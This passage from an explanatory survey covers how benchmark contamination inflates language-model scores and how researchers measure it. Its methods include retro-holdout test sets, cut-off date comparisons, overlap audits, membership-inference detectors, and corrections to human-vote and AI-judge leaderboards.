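In a simplified version of their argument, the true selection frequencies follow beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β. If n workers rate each photograph, the matched set is a mixture, and the share of it that looks like the unfiltered candidates is

(α + β)/(n + α + β)

With α = β = 2, this share is 29% for ten workers and 9% for forty.

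Engstrom and colleagues had forty workers rate each photograph again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for the replacements, which were meant to match them. Adjusting for the new ratings reduced the accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Even forty ratings per photograph are noisy, and two methods of correcting for that noise reduced the drop further, to 4.6 and 3.6 (±1.5) points. Both teams therefore attribute most of the drop to difficulty, although Recht and colleagues thought they had matched the photographs well on selection frequency. The remaining 3.6 points could be inflation or some other difference between the sets.

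The same error can affect a new version of a language benchmark. Suppose its writers draft questions that are harder on average than the old ones, then keep those that ten testers found just as easy. The new test will still be too hard, and scores on the old one will look inflated.

### A new version of GSM8K

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested whether models' scores on GSM8K were inflated. Their employer, Scale AI, had people write the 1,205 new problems of GSM1k without help from language models. The writers aimed for the same mix of solution lengths as in GSM8K. Their answers tended to be slightly larger, so the researchers discarded some problems until the answers matched those in GSM8K in size. This avoids one of the objections to GSM-Symbolic, whose altered problems seemed to contain larger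 numbers than the originals.

GSM8K and GSM1k appear to be about equally hard. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. When shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. Two models trained on text from before GSM8K's publication also each scored about the same on both sets.

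The researchers tested models available in mid-2024, and some scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. An earlier version of the paper gave a figure of 13 points. If a model solves about 80% of each set, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a gap of three points could be due to chance. The pattern across related models is more convincing, since nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k, whatever their size. These models could still solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of GSM1k, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

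The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. They may still have trained on GSM8K, since strong models have little to gain from a leak on an easy test. Zhang, Da and colleagues also think that strong models learn to solve such problems whether or not the test has leaked. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company kept the test out of only that model's training data.

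Leaked problems explain only part of the gap. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more accuracy on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, one of the models with the largest drops, gave GSM8K a fairly low probability. Its developers had used a second model to reward correct reasoning steps, and the researchers suspect that this gave Math-Shepherd information about GSM8K's solutions. The Llemma models, by contrast, had a few GSM8K examples in their training data and showed almost no drop.

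Comparing a model's scores on an old test and a new version of it estimates the total benefit the model got from the old test being public. This includes the benefit from leaked answers and indirect effects, such as developers choosing the version of a model that scored best on the test. The estimate is correct only if the new items are as hard for the model as the old ones would have been without that benefit.

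### Stricter checks of similarity

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, propose a stricter standard for new versions of old tests. Machine-learning researchers normally set aside a holdout, a random part of a dataset that they keep out of model development. Haimes and colleagues call a test written later to serve the same purpose a retro-holdout. It has to pass four checks:

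- Models older than the original test do about equally well on both sets.
- A classifier trained on labelled examples can't tell old items from new ones.
- People can't pick out the new item when they see it with two old ones.
- The items within each set are about as similar to one another in meaning.

"Benchmark Inflation: Revealing LLM Performance Gaps Using Retro-Holdouts" compares models' scores on part of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, with their scores on a retro-holdout, a set of new questions written to match the originals. TruthfulQA's builders had filtered some of its questions by discarding those GPT-3 answered correctly. The study excluded these filtered questions because that version of GPT-3 was no longer available to repeat the filtering. Some of the twenty models tested scored up to 16 points higher on the remaining original questions than on the new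 ones. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B.

The gaps for closed models were therefore much larger than on GSM1k. This may be because a strong model can work out a new arithmetic problem, while having memorized that one popular belief is false doesn't help it with a different belief.

Another explanation is that the new questions were harder. TruthfulQA's writers probably used many of the best-known misconceptions, so Haimes and colleagues had to find others. Websites may correct these less often, which would make the questions harder for a model trained on a lot of web text, even without any leak. The check with older models might miss this difference because those models are weak. Haimes and colleagues compare them to a young child who gets the same score on a secondary-school and a university mathematics exam because she can answer only the primary-school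 questions on each. The researchers gave the older models extra help, such as worked examples, but for two of the three, the estimated difference in difficulty had a margin of error of more than 7 points.

Haimes and colleagues also revised their questions until they passed the checks, which is weaker evidence than passing on the first attempt would be. When they applied the same checks to the 50 GSM1k problems then public, a classifier could distinguish them slightly from GSM8K problems. This does not refute the GSM1k results, since problems can differ in style without differing in difficulty.

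### Items from before and after the cut-off

Some websites publish new problems regularly, so researchers can compare older and newer problems without writing any themselves. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo on problems from Codeforces, which runs programming contests, and Project Euler, which publishes mathematical puzzles. Both models had a cut-off of September 2021.

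A lower score on later problems could simply mean that the problems had become harder. Roberts and colleagues therefore also counted how often each problem appeared on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and fitted

pass rate ~ (difficulty + GitHub mentions) × after cut-off

The multiplication lets the effects of difficulty and mentions change at the cut-off. Problems with more GitHub mentions had higher pass rates only if they were published before the cut-off. If these problems were simply easier, the link should also hold after the cut-off, so this pattern is better evidence of exposure than a drop in pass rate alone. It is not conclusive, because recent problems have had less time to appear on GitHub, which makes a link harder to detect. GPT-4 also trained on a small amount of text from after its cut-off.

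In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) compared whole datasets, testing 12 models on 16 classification tasks. The dataset was older than the model's training data in 136 model-dataset pairs and newer in 56. When the dataset was older, models were significantly more likely to do better than a baseline that always guesses the most common label. Release year explained only 0.1% of the variation in the scores of smaller models fine-tuned on each task, which suggests that the later datasets were not harder.

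Li and Flanigan describe date comparisons as good at catching contamination but prone to false alarms. They define contamination broadly, to include training examples for the same task as well as leaked test items. The 192 pairs reuse the same models and datasets, so they are not independent, and the statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of the result. A late publication date also doesn't guarantee that the data was secret until then. The GPT-3 models did unusually well on one later dataset, but its creators had already run it through GPT-3, so OpenAI might have kept the data.

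Other studies try to hold difficulty fixed in different ways. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) tested GPT-4o on programming tasks in four languages. In Java, the model's pass rate was 52.0% on tasks from before its cut-off and 32.8% on later ones. In Scala the rate fell from 35.8% to 21.6%, but in OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training data, it stayed low and steady. If the later tasks were harder, all four rates should have fallen, although low rates have less room to fall.

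Cut-off dates matter most in forecasting tests, where the training data of a model with a late cut-off may already include the outcomes. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on questions resolved before their cut-off than on those resolved later. Cloud-based models' lead over locally run ones shrank from 35.8% to 8.9% when the comparison used only the later questions.

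A small difference between older and newer items does not show that leakage had little effect. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 did 1.6 points better on periods it might have trained on, with an interval from −5.3 to 8.5. The interval covers sampling error only. The periods also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty, so leakage could have had a much larger effect that harder questions cancelled out. The paper accordingly refuses to use the interval as a limit on the effect of contamination. (Publication date can also mislead tools that look for leaked text, because newer texts differ from older ones in vocabulary and subject.)

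### Rewriting dated items

*LiveCodeBench* (2024) is a coding benchmark whose maintainers keep adding new problems. Several models did clearly worse on problems published after their cut-offs. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) used o4-mini to rewrite 400 of these problems without changing their solutions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop on the rewritten problems.

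Zhang, Dev and colleagues conclude that a drop after the cut-off is a fragile sign of contamination. Their experiment is also evidence that the original drop probably occurred because the models recognised the wording of the older problems. If the later problems had required harder algorithms, the drop should have survived the rewriting, which left the required algorithms unchanged. The drop could also have disappeared because the rewriting happened to make the older problems harder to understand or the newer ones easier.

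The rewriting had less consistent effects on questions about dated news events from Wikipedia:

| Model | Change after cut-off, original wording | Change after cut-off, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | −2.7 points | −0.6 points |
| GPT-4 | −1.0 points | +2.8 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | −7.6 points | −5.0 points |

About two-thirds of GPT-4o-mini's drop remained. A model that has learned about an event can still answer a reworded question about it, just as exposed models in LeakScale could still use a leaked pairing after the task changed.

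Zhang, Dev and colleagues also had o4-mini write 1,643 difficult questions based on mathematics and physics preprints. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after the models' cut-offs. The researchers suggest that later papers may have produced easier questions. When they blanked out words in the abstracts of such papers, most models scored lower on those published after the cut-off, by 3.5 to 5.3 points in one set of three models and 0.7 to 2.3 points in another.

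To see why, they chose 40 papers known to be in the training data of the open model OLMo2-7B and estimated which documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked as the most influential document for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the generated ones. A benchmark made of generated questions could therefore show no drop even if every source paper was in the training data.

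### Comparing the drop in two models

A second model can serve as a check on whether newer items are harder. Suppose model A has an early cut-off and model B a late one. B may have trained on items published between the two cut-offs, but A can't have, and neither has seen items published after both. In an invented case, they score:

| | Published between the cut-offs | Published after both |
|---|---|---|
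| Model B (late cut-off) | 70% | 45% |
| Model A (early cut-off) | 50% | 35% |
| B's lead | 20 points | 10 points |

The difference-in-differences estimate is B's lead on the items published between the cut-offs minus its lead on those published after both:

(70 − 50) − (45 − 35) = 10 points

The average effect on B of exposure to the items published between the cut-offs is an estimated 10 points. This is B's 25-point drop from those items to the later ones, minus A's 15-point drop. A had seen neither set, so the later items are probably harder. Subtracting B's 10-point lead over A on the later items from its 20-point lead on the earlier ones gives the same estimate. Neither model has seen the later items, so B is probably the better model.

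This is correct if B's lead would have been the same on both sets without the exposure. B would then have scored 60% on the earlier set. The later items can be harder, as long as the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points. If later contests include more geometry, and B is better than A only at algebra, B's lead will shrink even if nothing leaked.

Scores near 0% or 100% cause a similar problem. Suppose B scores 40% and A 20% on the earlier items, and the later ones are so hard that B scores 12% and A 5%. The estimate is 20 − 7 = 13 points, but this could occur without any leak, because B can't lead by 20 points when it solves only 12% of the items. Scores near 100% can instead hide a real effect. If both models solve almost all the earlier items, B can't lead by much on them.

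An analyst can see how much this matters by assuming that the ratio of the two models' odds of success, rather than the gap in points, would have stayed the same. This gives 9.7 points in the first example, so the choice hardly matters there. In the second it gives less than one point. She can also divide the items published after both cut-offs into an earlier and a later half. B's lead should be about the same in each, and a large change would suggest that the method is unreliable for these models.

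She also needs many items, because the errors in four scores add up. With 200 items in each period, the estimate of 10 points would have a standard error of about 7 if the models' errors were independent.

### Difference-in-differences during training

The same method can compare versions of a single model. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) applied it to a 4-billion-parameter model around the release dates of several benchmarks. The correct answers did not become more probable after a benchmark's release, although leaked copies should have had that effect. Accuracy on one group of items fell by about one point. The paper treats this as evidence that leakage is not the main explanation for its findings, but not as proof that nothing leaked.

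Lesci and colleagues measure memorisation in the same way, by comparing text a model trained on with held-out text:

τ = [Y_c(trained) − Y_(g−1)(trained)] − [Y_c(held out) − Y_(g−1)(held out)]

Y is the average log-probability the model assigns to the text, g − 1 is the step just before it trained on the text, and c is a later step. Both kinds of text become more predictable as the model improves, and the subtraction removes this shared improvement. The method also assumes that training on a text has no effect before it happens.

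It is much more plausible here that the two groups would otherwise have changed equally, because the training text was in random order, whereas different models differ in many ways that their developers chose.

Lesci and colleagues applied this to Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using 14,300 passages from the training data and 2,000 held-out ones. Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. Training on a passage had the strongest immediate effect when the learning rate was high, but the model had often forgotten such passages by the end of its first pass through the data, and it remembered the last passages best. This agrees with the leakage experiments in which the effect of early copies of test questions faded. However, Lesci and colleagues estimate an effect on the probability of a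 text, which can rise without the model answering more questions correctly.

### What new items leave in the score

Regularly refreshed benchmarks such as LiveCodeBench let testers evaluate a model only on problems published after its cut-off. A fair comparison of several models requires problems published after the latest of the models' cut-offs. Each new model can therefore shrink the usable set, so maintainers have to keep adding problems. Scores from different periods are also hard to compare, since a fall from 60% to 50% may only mean that the newest problems are harder.

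A new test that closely matches the original also has its artifacts, so it won't expose models that rely on them. Haimes and colleagues acknowledge that their retro-holdout keeps any biases in the original questions.

Newly written items also do not remove differences in how much models have been trained for the task. Fine-tuning on the 600,000 mathematics problems that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used would probably help a model on GSM1k about as much as on GSM8K. A model fine-tuned this way could outscore one that was not by 19 points on both tests and still show no gap between its own two scores.

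## Overlap audits and contamination detectors

Writing new items is slow, and it doesn't show which old ones leaked. Developers have the training data, so they can look for leaked items directly. In an overlap audit, a program searches that data for word sequences that also appear in the test, and the auditor compares the model's scores on items with and without a match.

### Matching word sequences

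Most audits look for n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens. With n = 8, an item matches if any eight tokens in a row also occur in the training data. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) describes the very different rules developers have used. OpenAI searched for runs of 8 to 13 words when it audited GPT-3, but for GPT-4 it checked three random strings of 50 characters from each item. For PaLM, Google counted an item as contaminated if more than 70% of the item's n-grams appeared in the training data. Meta's rule for Llama 2 allowed up to four mismatched tokens. Many of these audits found many matches but little or no benefit to the model.

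Singh and colleagues suspected that poor matching rules had hidden the benefit. Their method, ConTAM (Contamination Threshold Analysis Method), judges a rule by how well models do on the items it flags. Each rule gives every item a contamination score from 0 to 1, such as the share of its tokens that fall inside a match. Items above a chosen threshold count as contaminated, and the rest are clean. The estimated performance gain is then

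EPG = score on all items − score on the clean items

A strict threshold leaves leaked items in the clean group, and a loose one removes items that only share a stock phrase with a web page. For each model and benchmark, the researchers chose the threshold that maximized EPG divided by its approximate standard error, σ/√N, where N is the number of clean items and σ is the standard deviation of the results on the full benchmark.

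One study compared four rules for scoring the overlap between benchmark items and training data, using 13 benchmarks, four Llama 1 models (7 to 65 billion parameters) and three Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion). The most sensitive rule counted only the longest match in each item. It detected a significant gain in 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, while the three rules that add up all the matches detected one in 33 to 37. Adding up matches can give a high score to an item that shares several unrelated phrases with several unrelated pages.

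Short matches were also informative. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the search matched 67.9% of items with n = 8 but only 33.8% with n = 10, and Llama 65B did better on the items matched only with n = 8. Ignoring phrases that occurred only once in the training data also excluded items on which the model did better. Allowing for mismatched tokens made almost no difference.

With the best rule for each benchmark, the estimated gains for Llama 65B were 18 points on the programming test HumanEval and 25 on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with roughly 2 to 8 points for the largest Pythia models. On about half of the benchmarks, larger models in the same family gained more from matched items. The larger Llama models gained less on four benchmarks where they already scored highly, including PIQA and TriviaQA. Both patterns fit the controlled experiments, in which larger models benefited more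 from the same leak as long as they had room to improve.

### Whether the matches caused the gains

Singh and colleagues describe their analyses as "fundamentally correlational". An EPG compares different items, so differences in difficulty can confound it even when the matching is perfect. In the invented benchmark of 1,000 items, the EPG is 63 − 56.25 = 6.75 points, more than twice the three points that leakage added.

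ConTAM may make this problem worse, because it selects rules that find larger gains. Easy questions probably contain more common phrases, so a rule that flags easy questions would look like a good detector of leaks. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this risk but doubt that such a rule would do well across many benchmarks. Picking the rule and threshold with the strongest result also exaggerates the gain through luck, just as picking the best of several models on a test set exaggerates that model's score.

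An example from Singh and colleagues shows how hard it is to interpret a match. A GSM8K problem asks how many of 650 wheels are left after someone assembles 57 cars and 73 motorcycles. Of the four Llama models, only the two larger ones solved it. The closest match in the training data mentions 84 cars and 73 motorcycles. They think this is probably real contamination, but a problem about 84 cars has a different answer. If the passage came from a similar exercise, it may have taught the models how to solve such problems, which is a legitimate use of training data.

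The finding that a single occurrence matters is also hard to reconcile with the experiments. When Schaeffer and colleagues put one copy of a whole test into the training data, their models still solved almost none of it. Those models were much smaller than Llama 65B, which may explain the difference. A matched phrase may also indicate reworded copies that the search missed. But confounding by difficulty would produce the same result, so I would not treat the 18 and 25 points as estimates of what leakage added. Removing the matched passages and retraining the model would settle the question, but it would be very expensive.

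### What matching misses

A search for shared word sequences will usually miss an item that someone has paraphrased or translated. Yang and colleagues found with Llama 2 that training on rephrased questions can raise scores a great deal. An auditor who counts such items as clean would underestimate the gain from contamination, because scores on those items are inflated too.

Comparing meanings instead of words could catch these items, but when Singh and colleagues tried this in a small pilot, the search missed many of the similar texts. Even a perfect search may flag legitimate training data, because a model can answer a factual question only if its training data contained the fact.

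Matching produces false alarms as well. The reading test SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, so almost any model will have trained on the passages but may not have seen the questions. On two of the ConTAM benchmarks, COPA and SIQA, the matching rules flagged up to about half of the items, but scores showed no significant gain from contamination. If nearly every item matches, too few clean ones remain for a comparison.

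### Detectors that need only the model

Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they use membership tests, which estimate from the model's behaviour whether a particular text was in it. The simplest test uses the loss, because training on a text raises the probability the model assigns to it. But a model also assigns high probability to ordinary text it has never seen. More elaborate tests adjust for how predictable the text is, compare it with slightly altered versions, or look only at its least probable words.

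Several of these tests seemed to work well, with AUCs of around 0.8 (guessing gives 0.5). But researchers had often used texts published after a released model's cut-off date as the ones it had not seen. This made publication date a confounder, because it affected both whether a text was in the training data and what words it contained.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how much this matters by building detectors that never consult the model at all. Theirs used only dates and words in the texts, and did better than the best published detector on all eight datasets they examined. The table gives the share of seen texts that each detector found at a fixed rate of false alarms:

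| Dataset | False alarms | Best published detector | Detector without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia events (WikiMIA) | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Image captions (LAION-MI) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Preprints from adjacent months | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Checking only whether a passage mentioned a date from 2023 onwards found 52.3% of the seen Wikipedia texts. The preprint set used only papers from February and March 2023 to remove this confounder. This largely worked, but the March papers were still about 25 times as likely as the February ones to contain terms such as "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month.

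These results show that the datasets can't distinguish a detector that recognises training data from one that recognises old text, though they don't prove that the published detectors fail. In *SoK*, Meeus, Jain and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in six datasets used across more than ten papers. They recommend random assignment where possible, for example by inserting unique random sequences into training data or by using the random train-test split that some open models come with.

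A second model can serve as a control when the texts can't be randomly assigned. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) runs the same detector on a "blind" model trained on entirely different data, so any success there must come from differences between the two groups of texts. Only the detector's additional success on the target model counts as evidence of exposure.

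Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, measured how well detection can work without the confounder. They trained more than 4,000 models of up to one billion parameters, each on a random half of a pool of web texts. Each text was therefore in the training data of some of these reference models but not others, and the detector checked which group the target model resembled. With 128 reference models and one pass through the data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 across model sizes, but it did not rise steadily with size.

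Repeated texts are easier to detect. For a model with 44 million parameters, two passes through half the data gave an AUC of 0.744, compared with 0.620 for one pass through all of it. A benchmark that appears on many websites might therefore be easier to detect than these averages suggest. But an outsider can't train 128 copies of a frontier model, so practical detectors are weaker.

Weak detectors are particularly unhelpful when few items have leaked. The best detector in the last row of the table finds 2.5% of leaked items at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items had leaked, it would flag about one leaked item and nine or ten clean ones.

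### Completion prompts and the order of items

Another test gives a model the beginning of an item and asks it to continue. A long, exact continuation is strong evidence of exposure. However, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, point out that this test only detects items memorized strongly enough to appear in the output, and that it has no guaranteed limit on false alarms. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, used a related test, asking 12 models to list the variables in six published causal graphs. The test flagged five of the 72 model-graph pairs, all involving the same graph, which has only seven variables. A model might guess most of them from the description in the prompt.

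Oren and colleagues' own test does control false alarms. It uses the order in which a benchmark's file lists its items. If the order is arbitrary, a model that never saw the file should have no systematic preference for it, whereas a model that trained on the file may find the published order more probable than a shuffled one. With m random shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) / (m + 1)

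If the published order is more probable than each of 99 shuffles, p is 0.01. Without exposure, the published order is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so this would happen only 1% of the time. Very small p-values require a huge number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also use a faster test that splits the file into segments. For each segment, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order, then test whether the average difference is above zero. The guarantee for this test is approximate.

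To see what the test could detect, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and ten test sets. The test missed all three sets that appeared once in the training data and detected all seven that appeared ten or more times, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

Oren and colleagues then tested four public models, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on ARC-Easy. They ran 31 tests, so the chance of at least one p-value this low without any leak is about 3% if the tests are independent. They therefore treat the Mistral result as borderline.

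*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of multilingual benchmarks, got a very different result with the same test, which flagged every open model examined except the base version of Gemma. These benchmarks may have leaked more widely, or their questions may not be in an arbitrary order. If consecutive questions share a passage, for example, any model will assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues found this problem in MMLU, where the test flagged 14 of the 57 files in models that could not have trained on them. The result for base Gemma is some evidence against the ordering explanation, because a natural order should have affected that model too.

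A clean result from the order test rules out very little, because the test can detect only a file that appeared more or less intact in the training data. If the items leaked one at a time through different web pages, as in Bordt and colleagues' experiment, the model would have no order to learn. The test also can't show whether exposure changed any answers.

### Detection after reasoning training

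Reinforcement learning can make a leak harder to detect without removing its effect on scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* leaked a random half of the questions from six benchmarks during supervised fine-tuning and kept the other half for comparison. After fine-tuning, the best of ten detectors had an average AUC of 0.89. After reinforcement learning on other questions, this fell to 0.80, and the AUC of a simple test based on loss fell from 0.75 to 0.61.

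The study reports that 7.1 points of inflation remained, but this figure compares the contaminated model with a clean one that had not undergone reinforcement learning. When both models had undergone reinforcement learning, the contaminated model's lead was 5.0 points, down from 8.8 before that stage, so more than half of the leak's effect survived. Further supervised fine-tuning on clean examples did not make the leak harder to detect, so additional training alone doesn't explain why detection became harder after reinforcement learning. The study attributes this to a common feature of reinforcement-learning algorithms that limits the influence of unusual answers.

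Detection was even less successful when the leak came at the end of training. Fine-tuning one 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on the benchmark questions, with worked reasoning, raised its average score from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet almost all the detectors did little better than chance. The model also became more confident on similar questions it had not trained on, which undermines any detector that compares leaked and unleaked items from the same benchmark.

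### Five types of contamination

Most of these methods look for the test items themselves. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, define contamination more broadly and classify it by the safeguards it gets past:

| Type | What reaches the model | Safeguard it gets past | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item, in any wording or language | – | Keeping the test private |
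| Derivative | The document the item came from | Keeping the test private | Tracking sources, or combining several in one item |
| Temporal | The outcome the item asks about | Tracking sources | Using events still unresolved at the cut-off date |
| Distributional | Many items with the same pattern | Writing new items after the cut-off date | Changing names, numbers and other details |
| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | Every safeguard on training data | Isolating the test and checking records of the run |

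When doctors build a private genetics benchmark from published case reports, a model trained on those reports may recall the diagnosis instead of working it out, even if the questions never leaked. Angulo and colleagues call this derivative contamination. Keeping a test private prevents only direct contamination, in which a model trains on the test questions themselves.

Whether something counts as contamination depends on the capability the test is meant to measure. Recalling a case report, for example, is contamination in a test of diagnosis but not in a test of medical knowledge. Distributional contamination is the most debatable type, because it overlaps with training on the test task. Angulo and colleagues accept that it is hard to separate from a failure of construct validity.

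They propose that anyone who publishes a score should also fill in a form with four fields:

- results for separate groups of items
- the test setup, including the number of attempts
- the safeguards against each type of contamination
- whether others can generate new versions of the test

"Unknown" is a valid answer because an outside tester can't inspect a closed model's training data. Leaving the answer blank would not show whether anyone had considered the question.

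Two outside coders read 41 documents to test whether other people could apply the categories. The documents were 12 system cards (the reports that companies publish with new models), 20 benchmark papers and nine third-party evaluations. For the first capability score in each document, the coders recorded how fully it covered the three other fields and each of the five types. Agreement was poor, ranging from 0.00 to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One coder who repeated some of the work agreed with their own earlier codes at 0.84.

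Some of the low agreement scores are misleading. The coders gave the same code for derivative contamination 79% of the time, but their score was 0.00 because almost no document discussed it, so they would have agreed on most documents by chance. The disagreement over acquired contamination was more serious. In 10 of 18 disputed cases, the coders differed on whether the category applied. Angulo and colleagues have since rewritten the rules for deciding when it applies but have not yet tested the new version.

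### What developers disclose

None of the 12 system cards mentioned any safeguard against direct contamination for the score the coders examined. Among the benchmark papers, 37% mentioned such a safeguard and 11% described it fully. No document covered all five types.

The companies may still have cleaned their training data, because the coders looked at only one score per document and ignored safeguards that a system card described for other benchmarks. The 12 cards also came from just four organisations. Angulo and colleagues point out that a system card may cover dozens of evaluations, which leaves little room for the details of each.

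Even so, readers of these cards could not tell whether the developer had searched its training data for the test behind the headline score. The reports on GPT-3, PaLM and Llama 2 did give overlap results for many benchmarks, though their matching rules varied. Singh and colleagues recommend reporting the share of items matched, the threshold and the estimated gain for each benchmark, which would fit in one row of a table. The gain would still be a correlation, but readers could use large gains to identify scores that need a better test.

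## Corrections to rankings from human votes and AI judges

Overlap audits compare scores on flagged and clean items, so they need a way to grade each answer. Open-ended tasks, such as writing a travel plan or a letter of condolence, have no answer key, so leaderboards for them ask people, or AI models acting as judges, which of two answers is better. On Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), the best-known of these leaderboards, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes. Leaked answers matter less there because users keep writing new prompts, but other causes can distort the votes.

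### From votes to scores

A model's share of wins depends on which opponents it met. The Bradley-Terry model deals with this by giving each model a strength β and assuming that

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

A program then finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. On Chatbot Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another beats it about 64% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, list the conditions for ranking models by strength scores fitted to votes. The votes must be an unbiased sample, a chain of comparisons must link every model to every other, and strength must be transitive. If voters usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits all three preferences, and the best-fitting scores can depend on how often each pair was compared. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected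 Human Feedback* (2026) avoids this dependence by defining the target as the best-fitting scores when every pair counts equally and the mix of prompts is fixed. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, also allow targets that don't assume each model has a single strength, such as a model's average probability of beating each of the others.

### The prompt as a confounder

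Frauen and colleagues describe model evaluation in the terms of a medical trial. The model that answers is the treatment, the rating is the outcome, and the prompt is a possible confounder. The estimand is E[Y(a)], the average rating model a would have received if it had answered every prompt.

In an invented version of the earlier routing example, a company receives 500 hard prompts and 500 easy ones. Its router sends 80% of the hard prompts and 20% of the easy ones to a strong model, and the rest to a weak one.

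| | Easy prompts rated good | Hard prompts rated good | All prompts in the logs | If it had answered every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 90 of 100 (90%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 66% | 75% |
| Weak model | 320 of 400 (80%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 72% | 60% |

The strong model is better on both kinds of prompt but looks six points worse in the logs. An analyst can correct this by averaging each model's results over the same mix of prompts:

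E[Y(a)] = Σ P(x) × E[Y | model a, prompt type x]

She also gets 75% if she weights each rating by one over the chance that the router would pick that model for that prompt. Each easy prompt the strong model answered then counts five times (1/0.2), and each hard one counts 1.25 times (1/0.8).

Both methods assume that the recorded prompt type captures everything that affected both the routing and the rating, and that each model had some chance of answering each type. If the weak model never received a hard prompt, the logs contain no evidence of how it would have done. Frauen and colleagues also point out that people may be less likely to rate difficult or lengthy examples, and these missing ratings distort the ranking if they affect some models more than others.

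Choosing the models at random, without looking at the prompt, removes this confounding, even if some models are more likely to be chosen than others. LMArena shows the best models more often, which makes their scores more precise but does not by itself favour them. Retiring models is riskier because a retired model has been tested only on older prompts, so the date becomes a confounder if prompts have changed. Singh, Nan and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped receiving votes without any announcement.

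When prompts don't fall into simple types, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues use machine learning to predict who would win each comparison on each prompt. They then correct errors in the predictions with the recorded votes, taking into account how likely the platform was to collect each vote. Even a biased AI judge can supply the first predictions, because the human votes correct them. The guarantee still holds only if every pair has a chance of being selected and, once the prompt is known, whether a vote is missing is unrelated to the preference.

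### The win rate at equal length

Random assignment ensures a fair comparison of the answers, but judges may reward something other than quality. AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo judges each model's answers against a fixed set of GPT-4 Turbo answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that length can easily change the result. GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of comparisons with its own standard answers when told to give as much detail as possible, but only 22.9% when told to be concise.

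They therefore asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. Their regression predicts the judge's choice from three terms:

P(model wins) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(ΔL/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

The first term compares the general quality of model m and baseline b. In the second, ΔL is the difference in length, s is its standard deviation, and tanh makes each additional word matter less. The third term accounts for the difficulty of instruction x. Setting ΔL to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

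This narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places on the leaderboard as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. A Mistral model tuned by Snorkel, which gave answers more than twice as long as that GPT-4 version's, dropped eight places as its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%.

Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for this improvement is modest (p = 0.07). The closer match is consistent with the AI judge favoring long answers more than Chatbot Arena voters did, though those voters may also favor them to some degree.

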